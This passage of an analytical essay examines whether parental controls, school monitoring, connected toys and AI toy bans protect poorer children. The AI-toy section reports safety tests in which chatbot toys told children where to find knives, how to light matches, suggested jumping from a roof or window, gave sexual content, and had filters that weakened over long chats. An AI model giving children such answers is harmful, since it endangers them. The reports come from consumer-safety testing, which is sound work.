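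Critics of Meta use the MYST study to argue that parents aren't to blame for their children's heavy social media use. But if supervision has no effect, the study also weakens the case that poorer children are at greater risk because they are supervised less.

### Filters, curfews and reviews of the research

Filters are the parental control that researchers have tested most directly. Przybylski and Nash (2018), in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, asked parents whether they used a filter and their children what they had recently seen online. They first analysed existing European data, then ran a British study whose analysis they had registered in advance. In both, the link between having a filter and seeing sexual material was inconsistent and too small to matter in practice. Christakis describes this as essentially no benefit.

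Registering an analysis in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever result looks best afterwards, but it doesn't make families with filters comparable to those without. Parents may install a filter after finding something troubling on the family computer, which would hide some of its effect, as in the MYST example. Even so, a filter that worked well should have shown a clearer effect than this. One possible reason for the weak result is that a filter on the home broadband doesn't cover a friend's phone on the bus.

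The broadest evidence comes from a review of 40 studies by Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2024), *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* Some of the studies found benefits, some no effect, and others disadvantages, such as conflict between parents and children. Christakis cites the review as showing that tools to moderate children's screen use have minimal or no effect, but its findings were more mixed. Most evidence of this kind compares families who chose controls with families who didn't, so a review can show how consistently the two groups differ, but not what caused the difference.

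The Prudence Trust's *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (2026), a review of attempts to reduce compulsive use among adolescents, describes that research as fragmented.

Children also get around controls. According to Christakis, 45% of parents reported that their child had tried to disable or bypass them. Teenagers can use a private browsing window, change the time on a phone or open a second account. Instagram made using a second account easy by letting users switch between accounts, so a parent could supervise one and never learn about the other. Parents who are confident with technology may notice these workarounds sooner. If so, the same control would protect some families better than others, even if they all turned it on.

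Britain recently asked families to try specific restrictions, and one seems to have worked fairly well. For the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), researchers questioned 13- to 17-year-olds about three kinds of limit. A curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. improved sleep most consistently and was the easiest for parents to enforce, and many families kept it after the study ended. Under one of the other limits, teenagers were often angry or distressed, and many moved to another device or platform.

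The curfew was easier partly because its automatic set-up reduced parents' daily work. This suggests that how often a parent has to act may matter more than whether they have to act at all. A mother could switch on the curfew on a Sunday and have it run all week while she was at work. But some families accidentally locked the whole phone, and the curfew interfered with homework platforms and messages about school. Fixing those problems takes time and knowledge that the automatic set-up was supposed to make unnecessary.

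These results come from families' own descriptions, so they can show what made a rule tolerable, but not how much extra sleep the curfew caused or whether it improved anyone's mental health. Teenagers also used social media more before the cut-off and early in the morning, and their use during the day barely changed.

Companies are much better placed than academics to measure cause and effect, because they can give a feature to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. TikTok did this with its screen-time tools and found that they reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, according to court documents that Chapman and Steinberg cite. Those tools work without a parent, but the same method could show whether parental supervision helps. Meta has the accounts and data to offer supervision prominently to a random half of families and compare the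 teenagers in the two halves. The comparison would have to include teenagers whose parents ignored the offer, because families who accept supervision may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Did social media harm poorer children more?

Time on social media is, on average, weakly linked to anxiety or depression (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026, *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*). Meta argues that social media has no effect on adolescent mental health across the population, citing a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It also notes that the share of American 12- to 17-year-olds with a major depressive episode fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024 while social media use rose or held steady.

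However, a small average effect does not rule out serious harm to some teenagers. If social media seriously harmed one teenager in ten and had no effect on the other nine, the average effect would be only a tenth as large as the harm to that one. Depression could also fall nationally while social media seriously harmed a minority, particularly if other causes of depression became less common at the same time.

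Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, has argued for years that researchers should look for that minority. In *Smartphones are bad for some teens, not all*, a 2018 article in *Nature*, Odgers suggested that online risks mostly follow offline ones and that a new digital divide might be opening between teenagers who were already struggling and those who weren't. Adolescents from poorer families in a North Carolina survey were more likely to report that trouble on social media had spilled over into fights or problems at school.

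That finding is more convincing than answers to a vague question about wellbeing because it concerns a consequence parents and teachers can see. But it doesn't show that social media caused the difference. Teenagers in poorer neighbourhoods may get into more fights anyway, and arguments that once started in a corridor may now start in a group chat. To show that social media harms poorer teenagers more, researchers would have to find that the same amount or kind of use does more damage to them than to richer teenagers. It isn't enough to show that poorer teenagers use it more and are unhappier, because poverty can cause both.

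Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is Odgers's best-known critic. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he blames smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among teenagers generally. Odgers replied in *Nature* that the evidence was mostly correlational and that young people who already have mental-health problems may use social media differently. Haidt answered that experiments show harm, and that studies of individuals miss effects on whole groups. A girl who quits Instagram while her friends stay on it may feel worse because she misses the invitations, even if they would all be better off without it.

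Protecting only the teenagers who seem vulnerable would leave many others exposed if Haidt is right. If Odgers is right, restricting everyone could take something useful from most teenagers without addressing what puts the rest at risk, such as violence at home or a lack of mental-health care. The two disagree less about inequality. Haidt also writes that the digital divide is now less about poor children's access to the internet than about their lack of protection from it.

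Pew's 2025 survey found that poorer American teenagers are more likely than richer ones to be online almost constantly, and that alone could mean they bear more of the harm. If MYST is right about stress, an hour online may also be riskier for a teenager going through an eviction or a parent's illness, and poorer families face some of these events more often.

Haidt's point about protection needs more evidence that poorer children get less effective supervision and that better supervision would have prevented the harm. But the parents in MYST were often already trying to intervene, and in the European survey, less skilled parents restricted more. Poorer teenagers may well have suffered more from social media, but these studies give more reason to examine the time they spent on it and the stress in their lives than their parents' failure to use the controls.

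## What happened when poorer children were given computers and school devices?

Families choose whether to supervise a child's social media use, which makes it hard to tell what effect their supervision has. The effects of home computers are easier to measure because several programmes gave computers to some poor children and not to others in almost identical circumstances. Any later difference between the two groups probably came from the computer. In two of the studies, researchers also examined whether parents' rules changed the result.

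### Romania's vouchers

In 2008 the Romanian government offered poor families vouchers worth €200 (about $300) towards a home computer. Families could apply if their monthly income was below 150 lei (about $65) per person. More than 52,000 applied, but the government could afford only 35,484 vouchers, so it gave them to the poorest applicants. The cutoff was a monthly income of 62.58 lei (about $27) per person.

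*Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010) compared children on either side of that income cutoff. A family on 62 lei is no poorer in practice than a family on 63 lei, but only the first got a voucher. Nobody knew the cutoff beforehand, so families couldn't understate their income just enough to qualify. If children's results jump at the cutoff, the voucher is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

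Interviewers visited 3,354 of the families in spring 2009. The voucher had raised the chance of owning a computer by more than 50 percentage points, and children whose families received one used a computer for three to four hours more a week. Their grades in maths, English and Romanian were about a third of a standard deviation lower, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about 63rd place. They scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on a test of computer skills. They also did better on a reasoning test that used shapes and patterns, although that gain shrank when the researchers looked only at families very close to the line.

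Games probably explain much of the lost schoolwork. Voucher winners were 14 percentage points more likely to play computer games every day, and less likely to read for pleasure. The education ministry had produced 530 free multimedia lessons for them, but somebody had to install them. Only 9% of the families surveyed had any educational software, while 65% had games.

About a third of the children had parents who set rules for using the computer, and a similar share had parents who set rules about homework. Grades fell roughly half as much among children with homework rules, and their computer skills were no worse. Children with computer rules used the computer less and learned less about it, but their grades were no better.

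Parents chose these rules themselves, so the rules may not have caused the benefits. A mother who insists on homework may also help with it, or send her daughter to bed on time. The interviewers also asked about rules after the computers had arrived, when some parents may already have been reacting to bad grades. Still, a parent who had never used a computer could enforce the more promising rule, provided somebody was at home to check.

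The Romanian study included only poor families, so it can't show whether the same computer would have done less harm in a richer home.

### Test scores in North Carolina

Vigdor and Ladd (2010), in *Scaling the Digital Divide*, could compare richer and poorer pupils using North Carolina's school records for 2000 to 2005. The records covered fifth to eighth graders (roughly ages 10 to 14) and included more than half a million yearly results. Erika Martinez co-authored the version published in 2014.

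When researchers followed the same pupils over time, test scores fell by 1% to 1.3% of a standard deviation after a computer arrived in the home. The drop was tiny, about half a place in a class of 100, but it lasted at least three years. Pupils with a home computer did score about 2% of a standard deviation higher than similar pupils without one, but that comparison is misleading because families who owned computers had other advantages.

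Family background mattered more for broadband. The researchers had no record of which homes were connected, so they estimated access from the number of broadband companies serving each postal area. Once an area had at least four companies, pupils who received free or reduced-price school lunches scored nearly 3% of a standard deviation lower in maths than before broadband came, while other pupils' maths scores hadn't changed. Reading scores fell by about 2.5% of a standard deviation among pupils on subsidised lunches and 1.2% among the rest.

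Vigdor and Ladd suggest that better-off parents monitored their children more effectively and steered them towards useful things. This is almost exactly the supervision argument, but they did not directly measure what parents did. A faster computer or a parent who could explain fractions might also have helped richer children.

Broadband appeared to do more harm to pupils who had no computer at home, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on home use. The researchers' explanation is that broadband persuaded many families to buy a computer, so the pupils still without one were a more disadvantaged group. That is plausible, but the data would look the same if something else had changed in those neighbourhoods at the same time.

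### Trials that found little harm

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. For *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, Fairlie and Robinson (2013) recruited 1,123 pupils without a home computer from 15 California schools, where 81% of pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. They gave refurbished computers to 559 randomly chosen pupils and made the others wait until the end of the school year.

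Pupils who got a computer spent about two and a half hours more a week on one, including 0.8 hours on schoolwork and 1.4 hours on games and social networks. This had hardly any effect on their grades. The estimated difference was 0.02 points on a four-point scale, and the margin of error ruled out a loss of more than 0.1 points, which is less than a third of the step from a B to a B minus. The researchers also found no effect on test scores, attendance, discipline or time spent on homework.

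The California result rules out a loss as large as Romania's for these pupils, but not one as small as North Carolina's, so the California and North Carolina results could both be right. A simple trial would need about 186,000 pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 1.3% of a standard deviation.

Fairlie and Robinson also asked about parents' rules before handing out the computers, which makes their evidence on supervision cleaner than the evidence from Romania. Once they had a computer, pupils without a curfew spent an extra 2.9 hours a week on games and social networks, compared with an extra 1.2 hours for those with one. It seems that having a curfew was associated with a real difference in behaviour.

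Curfews made no clear difference to pupils' results. After getting a computer, pupils without a curfew did 0.22 standard deviations worse in maths and those with one did 0.05 worse, but that gap could be due to chance. By contrast, pupils with rules about television did slightly worse than those without. Neither question was about homework, so the Romanian finding could still hold, but these results don't support it.

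In *One laptop per child at home*, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2015) studied the effects of giving primary school children in Lima, Peru, about 1,000 laptops to use at home. The children became much better at using that model of laptop, but the laptops had no effect on their achievement or reasoning. Their teachers reported that the children put in less effort at school.

| Programme | Effect on school results | Effect on computer skills |
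|---|---|---|
| Romania, computer voucher | Grades about 0.33 standard deviations lower | About 0.33 standard deviations higher |
| North Carolina, gaining a home computer | Test scores 0.010 to 0.013 standard deviations lower | Not measured |
| California, free computer | None detected | None detected |
| Lima, free laptop | None detected | About 0.8 standard deviations higher, on the laptop supplied |

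J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, suggests that Romania's result was worse than California's because home computers were more of a novelty there. The Californian pupils already used computers at school, in libraries and at friends' houses. Later studies of school laptops found no larger effects. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) reports minimal effects on rural pupils' education between 2007 and 2019. *Access to technology and foundational math proficiency among students* found a small improvement in basic maths under an Indian free-laptop scheme.

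### From home computers to chatbots

Researchers designed these studies to measure grades and skills, so the results provide very little evidence about safety. In Romania only 14% of the families had internet access, so most of the children had little chance to meet strangers online or confide in a chatbot. The Romanian study did cover behaviour problems, self-esteem, smoking and drinking, and found no consistent effect. But a child in distress who gets a bad answer from a chatbot faces a different kind of danger from a child who plays too many games.

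The studies are more useful on schoolwork, but chatbots change what a parent has to check. In 2009, a father could get his daughter to do her homework by requiring her to finish it before she played. Now she can have a chatbot do it in five minutes and truthfully say it is finished. Her father would have to work out whether she had learned anything, which takes more time and knowledge than enforcing the old rule did.

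The finding about the Romanian lessons applies better to AI. The lessons were free, relevant to school and made for exactly these children, but hardly anyone installed them. A study mode or safety setting that families have to find could also go unused, in rich homes or poor ones. Rules on computer time seem to have left children with fewer skills without helping them at school, and a parent who simply forbids chatbots may get a similar result.

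### When the school does the supervising

When a school issues a laptop, the school does much of the supervision instead of the family. It picks the filter, installs the monitoring software and decides who gets the alerts. The family usually can't turn any of this off, so for them it works like a built-in protection. K-12 Dive reports that 77% of US districts in a 2026 survey by CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, had banned social media on school-issued devices.

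Most American schools also monitor what pupils do. *Hand in Hand*, by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, reports the results of national surveys the Center conducted in summer 2025. Among teachers of grades six to twelve, 89% said their school used software that tracks pupils' online activity, such as their searches, emails or screens. Only 50% of parents said their child's school did this, and another 25% weren't sure. Of the teachers whose schools monitored pupils, 39% said the monitoring continued outside school hours.

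Poorer children are probably monitored more because they have fewer alternatives to school devices. If two girls write about wanting to disappear, one on her family's laptop and the other on a school Chromebook, only the second is likely to set off an alert. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021), 71% of teachers said their school monitored school-issued devices, while 16% said it monitored pupils' own. The center's *Hidden Harms* (2022) concluded that pupils in poverty, along with Black and Hispanic pupils, face more surveillance because they rely more on school devices. It inferred this from which devices pupils use, and a direct count of monitored pupils by income would be better evidence.

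The difference may also be getting smaller. THE Journal's *Student Device Access Skews Along Income, Racial Lines* (2024) reports a survey of high school students by the testing organisation ACT. Among those with family incomes below $36,000, 82% had two to four devices at home, up from 72% in 2018. The figure was 93% for those with family incomes of $36,000 to $100,000. Schools have also extended monitoring to pupils' own devices. By 2025, 29% of teachers at schools with monitoring, or about a quarter of all teachers surveyed, said it covered these devices.

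School monitoring may therefore give poorer children more supervision than other children get, the reverse of the pattern with parental controls. Whether this makes them safer depends on what happens after an alert.

### Alerts, false alarms and discipline

Someone at the school has to read an alert and know how to respond. In the 2022 survey, 65% of teachers at schools with monitoring said they were responsible for following up on at least one kind of alert, but only 31% had received guidance on using the system. While 77% thought their school handled alerts effectively during school hours, 60% thought so after hours, when a child whose parents are at work may need help most.

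Outside school hours, someone other than a teacher may respond to alerts. Of the teachers whose schools monitored pupils in the evenings or at weekends, 37% said that an outside public safety body, such as the local police, followed up alerts. Only 16% named a health or social services agency. A police visit can save the life of a child who has taken an overdose, but it may do a lot of harm to a child who was quoting a song or whose parents are afraid of immigration officers.

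Schools also use the software to enforce rules. In the same survey, 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it had flagged pupils for breaking disciplinary policy, and 54% said it had led to a referral to a counsellor, therapist or social worker. These figures count teachers who had seen each outcome at least once, so they don't show how many pupils each school punished or helped.

False alarms are common where anyone has counted them. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the monitoring company Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

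Even fairly accurate software will produce many false alarms, because few pupils are in crisis at any one time. For example, if five pupils in a school of 1,000 were in serious trouble in a given month, and the software caught four of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, the school would get four real alerts and about 20 false ones. If poorer pupils did twice as much of their writing on school laptops than other pupils, they might be roughly twice as likely to have a real crisis noticed by an adult, but also to be questioned by staff about harmless writing, such as a poem.

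Monitoring affects pupils even when no alert goes off. *Sustained Surveillance* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2021) reports that 58% of pupils who knew their school monitored them agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because of it, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. Schools want some of that caution, but it may also stop a boy from looking up whether his stepfather's behaviour is normal. He can search on his own phone if he has one, but he may not search at all if the school laptop is the only computer he can use in private.

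In 2022, 73% of parents were comfortable with monitoring during school hours, but only 48% were comfortable with it at all times. Among pupils, the figures were 63% and 30%. But families can't decide whether to accept monitoring if they don't know about it. Of the parents whose child used a school device, 83% remembered signing a form for it, and fewer than half of those remembered that the form covered tracking.

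### A breach that no parent could prevent

Schools also hold records that families can't protect. In December 2024 a hacker used a stolen login to enter a customer support portal run by PowerSchool, whose software stores pupils' records for thousands of North American schools. Prosecutors said the hacker, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, then threatened to release data on more than 60 million pupils and 10 million teachers unless the company paid about $2.85 million in Bitcoin. Depending on the school, the records included home addresses, medical information and Social Security numbers. PowerSchool paid a ransom, but in 2025 criminals used the same data to try to extort money from individual school districts.

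No amount of supervision at home would have helped. The school had chosen PowerSchool, and many parents had probably never heard of it. A software engineer's daughter and a cleaner's son at the same school were equally exposed, because their safety depended on how well the company protected a login.

Families may have differed more in how they responded to the PowerSchool breach than in how exposed they were. PowerSchool offered free identity protection, but someone had to read the notice and enrol. To stop a thief from borrowing in a young child's name, an American parent has to send proof of identity to three credit agencies. Even when a breach exposes children equally, it can create supervision work for parents, and those with the least time are the most likely to leave it undone.

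The case was unusually large, but data breaches at schools are not rare. In the 2025 surveys, 23% of teachers said their school had had a large-scale data breach in the previous school year. The figure was 28% among teachers who used AI for many school tasks and 18% among those who used it for few or none. The difference may arise because extra software gives thieves more ways in, or because schools that use a lot of AI hold more data and notice more breaches.

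### AI guidance in poorer schools

Schools could make up for parents who know little about AI, but poorer schools started later. In a 2024 survey by RAND, a US research organisation, 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools said their school or district had given guidance on AI, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools. That autumn, RAND found that 67% of low-poverty districts and 39% of high-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI.

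The share of US districts with formal AI guidelines has since risen to 79%, from 57% a year earlier, according to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees education. The figure is national, so it doesn't show whether the poorest districts have caught up or make up most of the remaining 21%.

District guidelines also have to reach pupils. Education Week (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten educators said high school students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. But teenagers said that when they discussed AI with teachers, the most common topic was when they could use it for schoolwork. A pupil who knows that rule may still not know what to do if a chatbot gives her dangerous advice about dieting.

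In the Common Sense Media survey, however, poorer children were the most likely to say their school had discussed using AI safely. Teachers in poorer schools may have caught up since 2024, or they may be giving warnings with little training. To find out which, researchers would have to test what pupils in rich and poor schools do when a chatbot gets something wrong.

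## What did internet-connected toys and cameras show?

Parents rarely choose their school's record system, but they choose the toys and cameras they bring home. Many now have a microphone or camera and an internet connection, and several have let strangers listen to children, watch them or copy their personal details. A knowledgeable owner could have prevented some of these incidents, but would have had to inspect the company's servers to prevent others.

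### VTech and CloudPets

VTech, a Hong Kong toy maker, ran an online platform where parents could download apps for its electronic toys. By November 2015, about 2.25 million parents had created accounts for nearly 3 million children, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2018). That month, a journalist told VTech that a hacker had broken into its network and accessed customers' personal information. For some services, parents had given VTech their child's name, birth date and gender.

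Careful parents were no safer than careless ones, because VTech's privacy policy would have reassured a parent who read it. The policy promised to encrypt most of the information that families submitted, and the FTC alleged that the company hadn't done so. The legal blog Password Protected (2018) adds that VTech did encrypt photos and audio files, but kept the keys in the database the hacker reached. VTech settled for $650,000, about 22 cents per child, and agreed to independent security audits for 20 years.

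CloudPets were soft toys that let parents and children send each other voice messages through a phone app. In February 2017 security researchers revealed that the maker, Spiral Toys, had left a customer database on the open internet without a password. The database covered more than 800,000 accounts and included the locations of about two million recordings. Parents could choose strong passwords for their own accounts, but they could not secure the company's database.

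In both cases the only sure protection was not to sign up, and parents had no particular reason to refuse.

### The doll that Germany banned

My Friend Cayla was a talking doll that connected to a phone by Bluetooth without a password, so a stranger within range could listen or talk to a child through the doll. To prevent this, a parent had to know the connection was open and keep the doll switched off when nobody was playing with it.

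German law already prohibited transmitters disguised as everyday objects that could secretly record people. In February 2017 the country's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), applied that law to Cayla and had the doll taken off the market. This protected families who might have bought one, even if they knew nothing about Bluetooth.

The regulator assumed that parents who already owned the doll would make sure it posed no risk. It planned no proceedings against them and didn't ask shops who the buyers were. Conradis (2017), in *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll*, reported that the regulator advised destroying it. Families that missed the news kept a working listening device at home.

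Four years later, the Bundesnetzagentur (2021) still left some of the checking to shoppers. It got more than 4,600 prohibited products removed from internet platforms in 2021, up from 2,170 in 2020, but it also advised anyone buying a connected product to find out exactly how it worked and read the data protection terms of its app.

### Ring's cameras

Ring, a maker of home security cameras, is the best-documented case because the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) gives figures for both the harm and the safeguard. Between January 2019 and March 2020, attackers got into the accounts of more than 55,000 US customers. Some used passwords stolen from other websites, which worked when customers had reused them. Others used software to guess thousands of likely passwords. In at least 910 accounts, the attackers did more than log in, such as watching live or stored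 video. Some spoke through the cameras and shouted racist slurs at several children, and one child became so afraid of her bedroom that she needed therapy.

A customer could have stopped most of these attacks with a strong password that she used nowhere else. From May 2019 she could also have turned on a second login step, such as a code sent to her phone. Fewer than 2% of customers turned it on that year.

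The usual explanations for low uptake of parental controls don't explain this figure well. These customers were adults who had paid about $100 for a camera because they cared about the security of their own homes, and they didn't need a teenager to accept an invitation. The FTC attributed the low uptake to Ring's failure to encourage customers to use the feature or to switch it on for new customers. Ring had also allowed thousands of login attempts a second from a single internet address, according to one of its own documents.

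The FTC alleged that Ring's customers "could not reasonably have avoided" the harm. A practice counts as unfair under American law only if this is true, so the agency had a reason to put it strongly. The claim is slightly overstated for the password attacks after May 2019, since an expert could have protected her camera in five minutes. It is clearly right about Ring's own staff. Until September 2017, every employee and hundreds of contractors could watch any customer's recordings, whatever password the customer had set. One employee viewed thousands of videos belonging to at least 81 women.

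Ring made a second login step compulsory in 2020. The change should have raised uptake from under 2% to nearly everyone, which would also almost eliminate any gap between richer and poorer customers. If the second step stops 90% of attacks on the accounts that use it (an invented figure), 2% uptake prevents fewer than 2% of attacks, while full uptake prevents 90%. The FTC's count of attacks ends in March 2020, so it doesn't show how much they fell afterwards. Ring denies breaking the law and says it had dealt with these problems before the FTC's inquiry began.

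The FTC later sent 117,044 payments to Ring customers, totalling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each.

### Laws on default passwords

California and the United Kingdom have turned some of the old advice to owners into duties for manufacturers. Manufacturers could once ship every camera with the password "admin" and leave buyers to change it. Since January 2020, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features. If people can log into a device from outside the home network, its manufacturer can comply by giving each unit its own password or making the owner create one before first use. Since April 2024, the UK has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices and required manufacturers to publish how long they will provide security updates.

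Bans on default passwords prevent an easy attack, but they would have done little in the four cases above. VTech and Spiral Toys exposed data on their own systems, Ring's customers had chosen the reused passwords themselves, and Cayla's connection didn't require a password at all. California's wider duty to provide reasonable security might have covered the doll.

The effect of such laws is hard to isolate. A company that redesigns a camera for California will probably sell the same camera in Ohio, so a comparison between the two states could show no difference even if the law worked in both. The UK's rule on updates depends partly on buyers, who have to look up the support period and consider it when choosing a product.

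### What the AI toys said

In the earlier cases, the danger came from an outsider or a company's employee, whereas an AI toy's own answers can be harmful.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several of these toys in 2025. One was Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) recounts that Kumma gave directions for finding knives and matches, explained how to light a match and drifted into sexually explicit conversation. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* quotes PIRG's finding that some of the toys had "limited or no parental controls".

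PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous items. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives.

In both years, the toys' safety filters weakened as conversations went on, which makes a parent's spot check misleading. A mother who sits with her son and the panda for the first ten minutes will hear the toy when its filters are strongest, and may reasonably decide to leave him alone with it while she makes dinner.

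Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered three other toys: Grem, a plush alien; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and Miko 3, a small robot. The testers used accounts with ages from 6 to 13 and judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children. When a tester posing as an eight-year-old said she liked jumping from high places, Miko 3's suggestions included "your roof, or a window".

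Alerts to parents were unreliable here too. After a tester made several statements about self-harm, Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the conversation. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and did not alert the parents. Notifications described as "real-time" arrived late, and parents' transcripts were missing words.

The testers deliberately raised sensitive subjects, so 27% is not the rate a family should expect at home. In Common Sense Media's survey of parents, only 4% of those whose children used AI toys knew of one saying something inappropriate, untrue or unsafe. Common Sense Media concludes that the true rate is much higher, but the 27% is a share of answers, while the 4% is a share of parents. The 33% of these parents who weren't sure whether it had happened may be a more informative figure.

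FoloToy quickly withdrew Kumma and ran a safety audit, and The National (2025) reported that the toy company Mattel had delayed its own AI product. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that the makers of Bondu and Miko 3 didn't respond to a request for comment on Common Sense Media's findings.

In KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*, Curio, which makes Grem, emphasised parental control: "Parents are always in the driver's seat!" To exercise that control, a parent still needs to hear what the toy is telling her child in another room. Curio also told CapRadio (2026) that it supported clearer industry standards, including independent evaluation.

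### Which families want them

Lower-income parents in the United States are more interested in AI toys than higher-income parents. *AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age eight, conducted for Common Sense Media. In the survey, 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one, though Klein reports that only 15% had already bought one.

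| Parents | Interested in AI toys |
|---|---|
| Household income under $50,000 | 65% |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | 45% |
| $100,000 or more | 39% |
| Black | 78% |
| Hispanic | 61% |
| White | 36% |

Robb and Mann describe the income figures as future interest, but they almost certainly include current owners. If 49% of parents owned or were considering a toy and 15% owned one, only about 34% were considering a first purchase, and the figures for all three income brackets are higher than that. The survey doesn't break down ownership by income, so it can't show whether poorer families have bought more of these toys or are only more interested in them. It also reports race and income separately.

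Even the ownership figure is uncertain. Parents of 348 children, about a third of the sample, said their child used AI toys, more than twice the share who said they had bought one. Some of the toys may have been gifts or belonged to friends, and some parents may have been thinking of ordinary electronic toys.

Parents rated helping a child learn as the most important benefit of a toy, with 70% calling it extremely or very important. 37% said the same about a toy keeping an eye on the child while the parent was out of the room, and 35% about giving the child something to do alone. Lower-income parents generally rated the benefits they were asked about as more important than higher-income parents did.

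For some families, an AI toy is partly a substitute for supervision. If parents allow the toys, Common Sense Media advises them to supervise conversations, especially at first, and to set time limits. A father who bought the dinosaur so that he could cook or sleep after a night shift can't easily follow that advice. In a survey of 1,000 British parents from BSI, the UK's national standards body, more than half said they would let a child use AI toys or devices unsupervised (*Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns*).

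Subscription pricing can also be harder on poorer families. Some of the toys Common Sense Media tested didn't work until a parent entered credit card details for a free trial, and some limited free use to 30 hours a month. A child who thinks of the toy as a friend may lose it when the family cancels the subscription to pay for something else.

### Do cheaper devices carry more risk?

A higher price did not guarantee safety in these cases. Ring's Stick Up Cams cost between $99.99 and $148.99, and the toy panda with the list of knives cost $120.

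Cheap devices could still be worse on average. A company that earns two dollars on each camera has little to spend on years of security updates, and part of a second-hand camera's support period has already passed. These are reasons to expect a difference, but they don't measure one. The UK's disclosure rule should make part of the question easy to check, because anyone can now compare published support periods with shop prices.

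The regulators' accounts of VTech, Cayla and Ring don't record what the affected families earned, and Robb and Mann's survey breaks down interest, but not harm, by income, so the claim that these harms concentrate in poorer homes is an inference. It is a reasonable one for AI toys. If families bought these toys in line with their interest, children in the lowest income bracket would be about 1.7 times as likely to have one as children in the highest. Harm from home cameras could easily concentrate in richer homes instead, since families that can't spare $100 for a camera aren't at risk of having one hacked.

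### The first bans on AI toys

California and New York have passed temporary bans on the sale of AI toys rather than rely on parents to supervise their use. Neither ban had taken effect by early December 2026, so the toys were still on sale for Christmas. The details below come from California's law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), and from the New York governor's announcement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026).

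| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 90 days after signing, in late February 2027 |
| Lasts | Until 1 January 2031 | Five years |
| Covers | Toys for under-16s that include a companion chatbot | Toys with built-in AI chatbots |
| Penalty | Civil liability, as for companies that run companion chatbots | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |

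California's bill passed the state Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The state's association of retailers opposed it. The law exempts stand-alone smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship with the user. The law's definition of a companion chatbot refers to a relationship "across multiple interactions", so a company might argue that a toy that forgets every conversation is still legal.

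Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argues that a four-year ban will leave researchers knowing as little about AI toys in 2031 as they do now. He cites Kumma as evidence that public scrutiny works, since FoloToy pulled the bear and audited it after PIRG published its findings. Scrutiny did work for that bear, but a year later PIRG found the same faults in a panda and a bunny from other companies. Testing after a toy goes on sale fixes one product at a time, and until someone publishes the results, families are the ones who find the faults. Hinduja's argument about research is stronger. Children can't take part in a study of toys that nobody may sell, unless the state makes an exception, and if AI toys do help some children learn, the families most interested in them will lose most from a ban.

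Maryland considered a middle course. According to a law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), its bill would have allowed AI toys but required labels and set safety and privacy rules, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. In May 2026, LegiList's *HB 1261* (2026) still listed the bill as only introduced. Federal rules are unlikely to fill the gap soon. The US product safety agency could act on a toy that chokes a child, but Crowell & Moring note that it regards psychological and emotional harm as outside its authority.

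Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reported that consumer advocates were urging more states on 3 December to follow California and New York. Both laws are aimed at companies that make and sell the toys, so, as with Cayla, families can keep the ones they already own. A child in Buffalo who gets an AI panda this Christmas can keep talking to it after the ban begins, as long as its maker keeps the service running.

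## Why might protection that needs no action reach poorer households better?

A ban on AI toys can protect a child whose parents have never heard of it. Injury researchers have long argued that protection that needs no action is more reliable than advice, and some public-health researchers think it is also fairer. Most of the evidence comes from subjects other than AI, such as smoking, diet and pensions.

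### Active and passive protection

William Haddon, an American doctor who became the federal government's first head of road safety in 1966, encouraged researchers to look beyond the careless driver. *A life course approach to injury prevention* describes the table he drew up, which divides an injury into the time before, during and after the event, and its causes into the person, the object involved and the surroundings. For a car crash, the driver's skill goes in one box and the brakes, airbags and speed limit go in others. Anyone who fills in the table will find several ways to protect a bad driver's passengers without improving the driver's skill.

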